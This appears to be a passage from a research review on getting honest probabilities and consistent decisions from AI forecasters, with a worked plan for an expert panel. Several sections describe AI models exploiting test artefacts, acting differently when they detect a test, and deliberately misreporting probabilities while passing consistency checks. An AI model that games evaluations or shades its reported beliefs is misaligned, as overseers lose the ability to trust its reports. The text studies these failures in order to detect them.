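Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) compared several algorithms on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. ReMax, which doesn't divide by the spread, produced the most accurate model, although the algorithms also differ in other ways. On 1,265 new questions, the model had a calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) of 0.067 and an average squared error (1 minus the quadratic score) of 0.199. The market's prices did better on both measures, at 0.043 and 0.151.

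In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used the quadratic score to train a small open-weight model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model searched the web during training, but only for information from before each forecast date. On 265 later questions, training cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model's squared error was 0.254, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but higher than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Training also raised the share of questions that the model answered from 79% to almost 100%, because a forecast of 0.5 earned a reward of 0.75 whatever the outcome, while giving no forecast earned 0.55.

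Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. When they rewarded only correct answers, its calibration error was 0.37. When they also subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence from the reward, the calibration error fell to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with this second reward had a calibration error of 0.21, which was better than the untrained model's 0.40 but still large enough to mislead anyone who relied on its stated confidence.

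Damani and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind doesn't favour deliberately giving a wrong answer, even though it is easy to forecast that such an answer is wrong. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

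The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so developers may set a minimum for the probability used in the formula. *AlphaBet* (2026) points out that the score is then no longer exactly proper. With a minimum of 0.01, for example, a forecast of 0 has a higher expected score than an honest forecast for any event with a chance below about 0.027.

Rewarding only calibrated confidence can also limit gains in accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared three rewards on questions with free-form answers: accuracy, the quadratic score, and the two combined. Rewarding accuracy alone made the confidence scores worse than a constant baseline. The quadratic score alone improved accuracy less than the combined reward did, possibly because a model that states low confidence gains little from a correct guess.

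None of this shows that a trained model seeks a high score when someone uses it. Suppose one system calculates which report will score best and another outputs its estimate. Under a proper rule, both give the same numbers and earn the same training reward. A user could try to tell them apart by announcing that the linear rule will decide the score. If both systems estimate 0.7, the first would then report 1 and the second would still report 0.7, much as most of the Ohio students kept reporting 60% under that rule.

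### A reward that exists only in the prompt

Promising a language model points in a prompt does not change its parameters, so a proper scoring rule guarantees only that honest forecasting is best for a system that values the points, believes the promise and maximises its expected score.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) describes a pilot that used a made-up currency called LLMCoin. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others predicted which answers would be correct. In the control condition, the predictors said only yes or no. In the other condition, they started with 1,000,000 coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, with instructions to maximise their final balance. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

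The predictors were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). But the size of a bet was informative:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8 |

So the predictors could tell safer predictions from riskier ones, and a user could treat the stake as a rough measure of confidence. The pilot doesn't show that the coins made a difference, because Todasco had no comparison group that was asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 100,000 with no mention of money. Such a group might have produced the same table.

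The bets also fit the stated goal poorly. A bettor who maximises expected coins at even odds bets the maximum of 100,000 on each of the safest predictions until the bankroll runs out. With these models' bankrolls, that would have meant about 94 maximum bets per run, or roughly 850 in total. The models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 or more. A cautious bettor would spread the money more widely, but so would a system that imitates the way people write about gambling, so the bets are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

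Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last in the runs with stakes, and by 2.9 in the runs without. Todasco suggests that losing coins gave the models a stronger signal. But the runs with stakes started 4 points lower, and much of their rise could come from learning to predict that the four strong models would always be right and the two weak ones always wrong. That rule would have been correct 86.2% of the time, and the runs with stakes reached 87.2% in the last round.

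### Attitudes to risk

If a model did value its score, its attitude to risk could distort its reports, as it does for people. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to find where each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. On this scale, a risk-neutral chooser switches at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

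They also reworded the question in 68 ways, changed the order of the options and varied the answer format. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by up to 1.5 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its figures show the opposite.)

A model that answers consistently across wordings may still answer differently when the task changes. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a dollar gamble from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to valuing the gamble about 8% below its average. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the discount grew from about 5% to 15%. Kimi K3 switched options at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.76 when choosing for a human. The researchers left Opus 5.5 out of the main analysis because it refused to answer so often. In one scenario,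 it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

Suppose Opus 5 treated its score like the dollars in these gambles. A 5% discount corresponds to a θ of about 0.4 and a 15% discount to about 1.3. Under the quadratic score, the model would then report a belief of 0.75 as 0.72 at the lowest stakes and 0.66 at the highest. But the experiment didn't test whether any model treats a score this way.

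Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average value of a gamble and base their choice on it. Older models usually made the same calculation but more often departed from it because of details in the story. The newer models' approach looks more like a method for solving exercises than a settled indifference to risk. All the gambles had even odds, so the results don't show whether models overweight small chances.

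*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports that all twelve models tested were risk-averse when choosing between investment portfolios. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for newer models, since most of the twelve were older or smaller, and they had to answer with a single letter. An investment question was also the only realistic scenario that made GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly cautious, perhaps because the training data contain so much advice to invest prudently.

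Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. They trained one small model to follow a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Because a developer can change a model's risk attitude this way, an attitude measured in one version may not hold for the next.

Models' ranking by caution seems to change least from task to task. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. They asked how risky each situation was before asking for a decision, to separate judging a risk from accepting it. Five models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the least cautious in drone navigation and the most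 cautious in the other two.

A designer needs θ to correct a report, and a ranking doesn't supply it. Fitting a standard model of human choice doesn't solve the problem either. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that prospect theory describes some language models and not others. It recommends checking that the estimates stay the same when words such as "likely" replace numerical probabilities.

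### Choosing the system with the best score

Developers and customers also use scores to decide which system to release or buy. This selection can affect a system's forecasts even if the system has no motive to score well and never receives information about its score. Properness concerns only the expected score, so the system that comes first in one test may have been lucky.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how this can favour overconfidence, as a contest with a single prize does. Suppose every question in a test depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A system that answers 0.5 throughout scores 0.75. A system that assumes one party will win answers 0 or 1 to every question, and scores 1 if that party wins and 0 if it loses. It averages only 0.5, but it beats the first system half the time. If the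 test includes overconfident systems that assume different winners, one of them will finish first.

Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models gamble like this. They recommend testing systems over several separate periods, with forecasts made from different dates, so that one lucky guess about a major event can't decide the ranking.

The choice of measure also affects which system wins. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. Paleka and colleagues point out that the second forecast is more useful but looks less calibrated. It has the lower squared error, 0.0085 against 0.0099, but the difference is so small that it would disappear in an average with less predictable questions. A designer who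 cares about rare events should therefore score them separately.

### Questions with known answers

A designer can score a model immediately on resolved questions, but the model may recall the outcomes instead of forecasting them. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a test in which two GPT-6 models were given only the question, event and end date of Polymarket markets. Both responded that they knew the outcomes of most of the markets in the test period, and the outcomes they gave were correct in about 98% and 99% of those cases.

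Restricting a model's searches to old pages doesn't fully keep later knowledge out of its forecasts. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021. Later events had influenced which old pages the search engine returned. Training cutoff dates are unreliable too. One version of GPT-4o responded that it had no knowledge of a November 2023 meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, but gave the exact date when the prompt listed its knowledge cutoff as November.

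A model can also use the fact that it is taking a test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so anyone asked the question in 2025 who knows it has already resolved can infer that the answer is no. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set can be inferred from their early resolution in the same way. A model that recognises this can score well on those questions without any skill that would help it forecast live ones.

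Recognition could also change how a model answers when it has no hidden information. Training includes many graded exercises, so a question that resembles one may prompt the careful calculation that earned good grades. A client's question about a real project may prompt something else, such as reassurance or caution. Mikaelson and colleagues, citing Needham and co-authors (2025), warn that models' answers about hypothetical choices may be especially unreliable if the models can detect an artificial test.

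This matters most for a designer who uses known-answer questions to build a correction curve, as Offerman and colleagues did with dice. If the model answers the dice questions as an exercise and the real question as advice to a client, the curve will be fitted to the wrong behaviour. The designer can check by asking unresolved questions in the same format, waiting for the outcomes, and comparing the model's calibration on them with its calibration on the known-answer questions.

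### AI forecasters, experts and markets

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. The main evidence besides the Metaculus contests is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, it avoids leaked answers because it includes only questions about events whose outcomes are still unknown. Some questions come from prediction markets, and the rest from databases of figures such as share prices and conflict statistics.

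ForecastBench's human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. An earlier report, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 in average squared error and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July, the institute had announced that AI probably already had caught up. Its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tested whether AI systems were more accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, and 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI. These results fit equal accuracy better than a clear AI lead.

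The comparison is indirect because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from one round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

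The AI systems' success in the Metaculus Cup supports the same conclusion. In July, two months before that contest ended, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI would match top professionals in about six months.

Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Most had received the current market price along with the question. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none, including the superforecasters, did better.

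Later tests that did not include the superforecasters had similar results. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replayed past markets for 12 models and found that research tools helped all of them, but none was as accurate as the historical prices. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a squared error of 0.205 on market questions, compared with 0.134 for the prices at the time. GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6 models, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

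Any comparison of AI forecasters has to account for which of them saw the market price. Afifi and colleagues found that every model came close to the market's accuracy when it could see the price, regardless of its own ability. Hiding the price raised the squared error of the leading models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured. Designers should therefore withhold the price if they want independent judgement, and start from it if they want the most accurate number for a question with an active market. An AI forecaster adds most on questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular firm's project will succeed.

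## Testing whether an AI's stated probabilities fit its choices

A designer can put the same question to a language model many times, each time in a fresh context with no trace of earlier answers. A human expert who has just answered 0.6 remembers it, and may then act to match. Yamin and colleagues use this difference to test a model's stated probabilities without assuming anything specific about what it values:

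1. Describe a case, such as a patient, and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition.
2. In a fresh context, describe the same patient and ask for a decision, without mentioning the probability.
3. Repeat this for many patients, then compare the probabilities and decisions with who really had the condition.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose a model reads descriptions of 100 patients, gives each a 0.6 probability of having a condition and, when asked separately, decides to treat 50 of them. The condition turns out to be present in 80% of the treated patients and 40% of the others. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 patients have the condition. But the treated patients were twice as likely to have it, so something in the descriptions influenced the model's decisions but not its stated probabilities.

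The sufficiency test checks for this pattern. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the outcome, then among patients given the same probability, knowing the decision should not help predict who is ill. The size of a failure is how much knowing the decision reduces the prediction error. Here, predicting 0.6 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.24. Predicting 0.8 for treated patients and 0.4 for the others lowers it to 0.20, a reduction of 17%.

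Risk aversion can't explain a failed test. Yamin and colleagues prove that the same condition holds for reporters who follow prospect theory, which includes loss aversion and probability weighting. These affect which decision follows from a belief, but two patients about whom the reporter holds the same belief still have the same chance of treatment. Recalibration can't repair a failure either, because any correction curve gives all 100 patients the same new probability.

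A model can report its probabilities honestly and still fail this test if its preferences vary from patient to patient. Suppose it gives older and younger patients the same 0.6 probability of having a condition but treats the older ones more readily, because delay would harm them more. If the older patients have the condition more often, the model's decisions will predict who has it even though the stated probabilities are the same. Yamin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the value of a decision depends only on the decision and on whether the condition is present. Without some such restriction, any pattern of choices would fit some set of preferences.

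### Whether choices follow the number

A model that states probabilities and makes decisions at random passes the sufficiency test, because its decisions predict nothing. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test, which checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

With two options, the share of patients treated must either never fall or never rise as the stated probability increases. A model fails if it treats 30% of patients at a stated probability of 0.4, 50% at 0.6 and 35% at 0.8. With a third option, such as deferring the diagnosis, a more general test is necessary, because deferral can reasonably become more common and then less common as the probability rises. Let d be how much more an option is worth when the condition is present than when it is absent. Raising the probability makes options with a high d more attractive relative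 to the rest, so the sum of each option's share of the decisions multiplied by its d must never fall as the stated probability rises.

Here is a pattern that passes, with d set to 1 for diagnosing the condition, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out:

| Stated probability | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
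| 0.8 | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.80 |

Yamin and colleagues don't know the values of d, so they search for any set that works, and a model fails only if there is none. This makes the test lenient enough to pass a model that treats fewer patients as its stated probability rises, because someone who preferred treating healthy people would choose that way. A designer who knows that the treatment is for sick people should also check that the model treats more patients as that probability rises.

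### Near-rational agents

Passing both tests is equivalent to behaving like some near-rational agent whose belief is the stated probability. The agents in this class choose how often to take each option. If q is the list of those frequencies and U(p) is an option's expected utility at belief p, the agent picks the q that maximises

(the sum of q × U(p) over all options) − C(q).

C is a convex function that represents whatever keeps the agent from always taking the best option. If C is zero, the agent simply maximises expected utility. If C is a constant τ times the sum of q ln(q), the agent usually takes the better option and errs less often when more is at stake. Suppose treating a healthy patient and missing a sick one each reduce utility by 1, and τ is 0.2. This agent treats 50% of patients when its probability that a patient is sick is 0.5, 73% when it is 0.6 and 95% when it is 0.8. Other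 versions of C describe agents with limited attention, or agents that balance utility against staying close to a default policy, as many training methods for language models do. The theorem excludes only the utility under which changes in belief never affect how the options compare.

One half of the proof is short. An agent in this class responds to a case only through its belief, so its decisions can't carry information about the outcome beyond that belief. Monotonicity follows from comparing the best frequencies at a low belief with those at a high one. Each set must do at least as well at its own belief as the other set would. Adding the two inequalities cancels C and shows that the weighted sum can't fall as the belief rises. For the other half, Yamin and colleagues use a theorem from convex analysis by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar to construct a suitable C from any pattern of choices that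 passes the monotonicity test.

The theorem also shows that stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes can't support a stricter test unless the designer makes further assumptions about the model's preferences.

### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient or survey data, and the others used probability models built by a pediatrician. For each task they sampled 200 cases and asked about each one five times. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

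| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the decision | Tasks (of 4) with strictly consistent choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

All 16 pairs of model and task failed the sufficiency test, which measured statistically how much information the decision adds to the stated probability. The failures were often too small to matter much. Adding the decision clearly improved predictions in only 8 pairs, and in several it didn't help at all. The task mattered as much as the model. On heart disease, adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 16%, and by 10% even for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

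On the monotonicity test, 9 model-task pairs were strictly consistent, meaning that the weighted sum rose whenever the pattern of choices changed. Another 6 were weakly consistent, meaning that the data were compatible with a sum that never fell but might sometimes stay level. Only Llama on the fever task violated monotonicity. No model was strictly consistent on the diabetes task.

Yamin and colleagues also repeated the probability questions with a notice that squared error would decide the score. They compared the typical change in the answer with the usual spread of answers to the ordinary prompt:

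| Model | Spread of repeated answers | Change when the prompt announces the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Two independent answers to the same prompt would typically differ by about 1.4 times the spread, so only Llama shows a visible effect. The other three models may have already been reporting honestly and trying to maximise their scores, which would give them no reason to change their answers, or they may have ignored the notice. Announcing the linear rule instead could distinguish these explanations. Yamin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, but their comparison covers only squared error.

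Llama's result suggests that adding a scoring rule to a prompt can do harm. On diabetes, Llama's answers to the ordinary prompt had a spread of only 0.04, but the notice about the scoring rule moved them by 0.25.

### Noise in a single answer

A spread of 0.1 is also a problem for the sufficiency test. Suppose half of the patients who received a 0.6 would average 0.5 over many repeated answers, and the other half would average 0.7. If the model's decisions follow those averages, the decisions will predict the outcome better than a single answer does. The model then fails the test because a single answer is a noisy measurement, even if its decisions reflect no other information.

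In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's belief as a hidden number that no single answer reveals exactly. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. They then inferred the hidden number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

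For the most capable models, one hidden number per case predicted most of the behaviour. When Smolin and Wilder compared pairs of cases, the predictions put them in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding a second hidden number per case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. A designer using a strong model therefore gains little from elaborate questioning, at least on tasks like these. The weaker models' stated probabilities were a poorer guide.

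Smolin and Wilder also reran the sufficiency test using the inferred number instead of a single answer. Their measure compares the information left in the decisions with how common the outcome is. It would be 17% in the example of the 100 patients, and it averaged below 5% for the highly capable models. The models and tasks differed from the earlier ones, so the results can't be compared exactly, but noise probably accounts for part of the earlier failures.

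A model's stated probability for a case varies partly because its reasoning varies. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So if the designer asks for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, the two answers may come from different reasoning, and an inconsistency between them doesn't show that either answer misrepresents the reasoning behind it. Asking for both after the same reasoning removes this source of disagreement but lets the model adjust its decision to match the stated probability.

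### Decisions with stated costs

An AI can pass the lenient monotonicity test whatever its preferences. A designer who specifies the loss from each type of error can apply a much stricter test, because each probability then implies a single correct decision. If acting unnecessarily causes a loss of F and failing to act when needed causes a loss of M, the AI should act when the probability that action is needed is at least F/(F + M).

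Smolin and Wilder described the same decision as a rule to act at a probability of 20% or more, as a choice in which a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1. All three imply a threshold of 20%. The strongest model they examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to this threshold under all three descriptions. Weaker models used different thresholds for different descriptions, and often accepted bets only at a higher probability. For such a model, a choice list made of bets would give a lower probability than a direct question, and the designer couldn't tell whether caution or confusion had caused the gap.

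Small models do much worse. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same response. The probabilities also changed by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, when the prompt mentioned costs, although costs are no evidence about whether an event will happen. A designer who wants a probability from a small model should ask for it before mentioning costs.

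Written reasoning reduced contradictions to 5–8% of decisions for three of the six models. The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities implied. After training, the same three models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when they used reasoning and the problem was worded in a way they had seen in training. On unfamiliar kinds of payoff, some models did worse than they had before training with a reasoning prompt.

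This training rewards agreement with the model's own stated probability, whether or not that probability is accurate. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assess coherence, not accuracy. Passing a consistency test is also weaker evidence about a model's stated probabilities on other tasks if a developer trained the model to pass that test.

Larger models also make choices that don't fit their stated confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence measured on static questions with behaviour in interactive settings. It found frequent contradictions when models bet on prediction markets, used tools and responded to a user's challenge, according to the summary in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026). *Confident at the moment of action* also gives a reason for caution about static questions in general, because in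 a chess game with hidden information, asking about isolated positions overstated performance in actual play by 28 points for one player and 41 for another. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models gave informative confidence estimates but mostly failed to use them. When wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, the models kept answering questions they should have declined.

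Models also describe their own preferences unreliably. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four diagnosis tasks and models to estimate the costs that best explained each model's decisions, given its stated probabilities. These costs accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions, while the costs that the models gave when asked directly accounted for only 24% to 58%. The higher figures are inflated for some models, because a model that almost always defers is easy to fit. A designer who plans to correct a model's reports for its preferences shouldn't get those preferences by asking the model.

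Including the model's own earlier probability in the decision prompt raised the match between stated probabilities and decisions to between 85% and 100%. The models also deferred less often, which changed the costs implied by their decisions. Including the probability is useful for a designer who wants decisions to follow it. But a test that includes it shows how a model uses a stated probability, and may not show how the model decides without one.

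### Logical consistency

Many forecasts can't be compared with a decision, and their outcomes won't be known for years. The designer can still check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, much as the complement check does for people's answers to choice lists. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested models' answers against identities from probability theory and found that they often deviated in systematic, human-like ways.

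Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a party winning an election and, asked separately, 0.6 to it not winning. Treat these as prices that a trader can change. A trader who moves a price from f to g earns ln(g/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − g)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't, which is the improvement in the logarithmic score. Moving both prices to 0.5 earns

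ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.041

whichever way the election goes. No other pair of prices guarantees more, so the inconsistency measures 0.041. For any probability a for an event and b for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero exactly when a and b add up to 1.

The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, as do answers of 0.89 and 0.01, but the guaranteed profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Every inconsistency is measured in the same unit, so the designer can add up results from different kinds of question. Paleka and colleagues use ten kinds. One checks whether rewording a question changes the answer, and another checks whether the probability that two events both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given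 the first.

They ran the checks on forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and compared the results with accuracy on questions that had since resolved. More consistent forecasters tended to have lower squared error. The correlation was 0.85 on questions from forecasting platforms, using a second measure that expresses each inconsistency in standard deviations, and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles, using the arbitrage measure. Some checks on conditional probabilities had correlations above 0.9, while others were poor predictors of accuracy.

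These correlations compare whole forecasters, and a more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting. Another experiment by Paleka and colleagues supports that reading. They built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the trader's profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. A designer can use the checks to compare candidate models on questions that will resolve in 2028, the date used in the benchmark they released. There is less reason to adjust individual forecasts this way, or to assume that the correlations hold among today's much stronger models.

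Logical consistency is also weak evidence that a model's decisions follow its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's probability for a patient equalled the average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact, weighted by how likely it considered each possible value of that fact. The models usually did worse than a simple statistical baseline, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Choosing rationally between gambles is separate from both properties. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites Tak and co-authors' finding that language models widely violated the standard axioms of expected utility, though less so when they reasoned for longer.

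### Consistent misreports

A model can pass the sufficiency and monotonicity tests while every probability it states is wrong. Suppose it reports 0.64 when it believes 0.75, as the risk-averse analyst with θ = 2 did, and moves its other reports towards 0.5 by the same rule. Patients who had the same number before still share one, so the decisions still add no information about the outcome beyond that number. The numbers also keep the same order, so the decisions still move in a consistent direction as the numbers rise.

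An observer using these tests would attribute the difference to preferences. If the model treats patients when its belief is at least 0.75, it acts as though needless treatment is three times as bad as a missed case. An observer who sees only the shaded reports finds a threshold of 0.64 and infers that needless treatment is 1.8 times as bad. Both accounts fit the decisions perfectly. The four reporters in the first section were indistinguishable for the same reason, and asking the question in a fresh context doesn't remove the problem.

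Stating the losses from wrong decisions can expose this kind of shading. If those losses justify treatment only at a probability of 0.7 or higher, a model that reports 0.64 and then treats the patient has contradicted itself. But the contradiction appears only if the model acts on a higher probability than it reports. A model that deliberately understated a project's chances could pass every test in this section by reporting 0.4 for success and 0.6 for failure, turning down an even bet on success, and keeping its answers to related questions consistent with 0.4. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests deceptively, and they describe a pass as a failure to disprove the reported belief.

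Checking a model's stated probabilities against outcomes helps only partly. If they are repeatedly wrong, the designer can recalibrate later reports, but can't tell from the errors alone whether the model is misreporting or is honest with poor judgement. A test also wouldn't detect a model that misreports only on live questions.

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can look for information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) did this with probes, small classifiers that estimate a hidden fact about a game from the model's activity. The probes could still estimate the fact from the layers where the model forms its action, but the action didn't make full use of it. The paper interprets this as a failure to use available information. Probes can therefore show that a model had information its answer doesn't reflect, but a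 model that was concealing the information could produce the same result.

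## A worked plan for a panel of experts and AI forecasters

In this invented case, a health agency imports its medicines through one port, where dockworkers will soon vote on a strike. Moving the shipments to another port costs $7 million. Leaving them costs nothing if the port stays open and $10 million if it closes for a week or more before 30 June. If the probability of such a closure is p, leaving them costs $10 million × p on average, so the agency should move them if p is above 0.70. The agency asks ten experts and three AI systems to estimate p.

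### 1. List outside stakes

The agency first asks each expert what they would gain or lose if the port closed, if the shipments moved, or if their forecast became public. One expert works for the haulage firm that would carry the rerouted medicines. The agency could still use this expert's forecast if it knew the size of this stake and subtracted it from their payment. The haulage contract is worth far more than any fee, so the agency uses the expert's knowledge of the port but leaves their forecast of 0.90 out of the average.

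The agency also doesn't tell the experts about the 0.70 threshold, because an expert who knows it can change the decision with a smaller lie. It checks who operates each AI system and what standing instructions the system has. If the forecasts later turn out to differ by employer, the list of stakes was probably incomplete.

### 2. Choose the quantity

The agency asks for a probability because a yes-or-no question about whether the probability is above 0.70 would hide how far each belief is from the threshold. If six experts believe 0.68 and four believe 0.95, the majority answers no, even though the average belief is 0.79. The yes-or-no question would be simple, however, and an expert would lose more by answering it wrongly than by slightly misreporting a probability.

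The agency defines a closure as seven consecutive days without container traffic in the port authority's log. If the experts' written reasons describe different events, such as a go-slow or a partial closure, the agency has to reword the question and ask again.

### 3. Choose a mechanism for the experts

The agency has four realistic options:

- An unpaid question is the easiest to understand, but gives nobody a reason to do research.
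- The quadratic score paid in money is familiar, but caution about money pulls reports towards 0.5.
- The binarized rule removes that pull for experts who combine the two chances of winning, which many people don't do.
- A choice list needs weaker assumptions, but a misreport costs half as much as under the binarized rule with the same prize.

The plan uses a choice list with a $200 prize. Each expert answers one list about a closure and one about no closure, and the row that will count is already in a sealed envelope. Healy recommends having people type a number, letting software fill in the rows with a single switching point, and putting the list in a scroll box so that people don't treat it as one big decision. The plan explains the payment in the instructions but leaves it off the answer screen.

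An expert who misreports by 0.1 on both lists loses only $1 on average, so the agency pays a separate fee for a written analysis. The agency must also honour one expert's existing contract, which pays $100 times the quadratic score.

Experts may also consult an AI system, perhaps one of the three on the panel. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same source. Banning AI use could make the forecasts less accurate, since the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts. The agency asks each expert for one forecast before they use AI and another afterwards. If the second forecasts cluster around one number, the agency averages the first ones.

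### 4. Set up the AI systems

Each system gets the plain probability question many times, each time in a fresh context and with no mention of a reward or the agency's costs. Turtel and colleagues sampled five answers per question. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.045 with five answers and 0.02 with 25.

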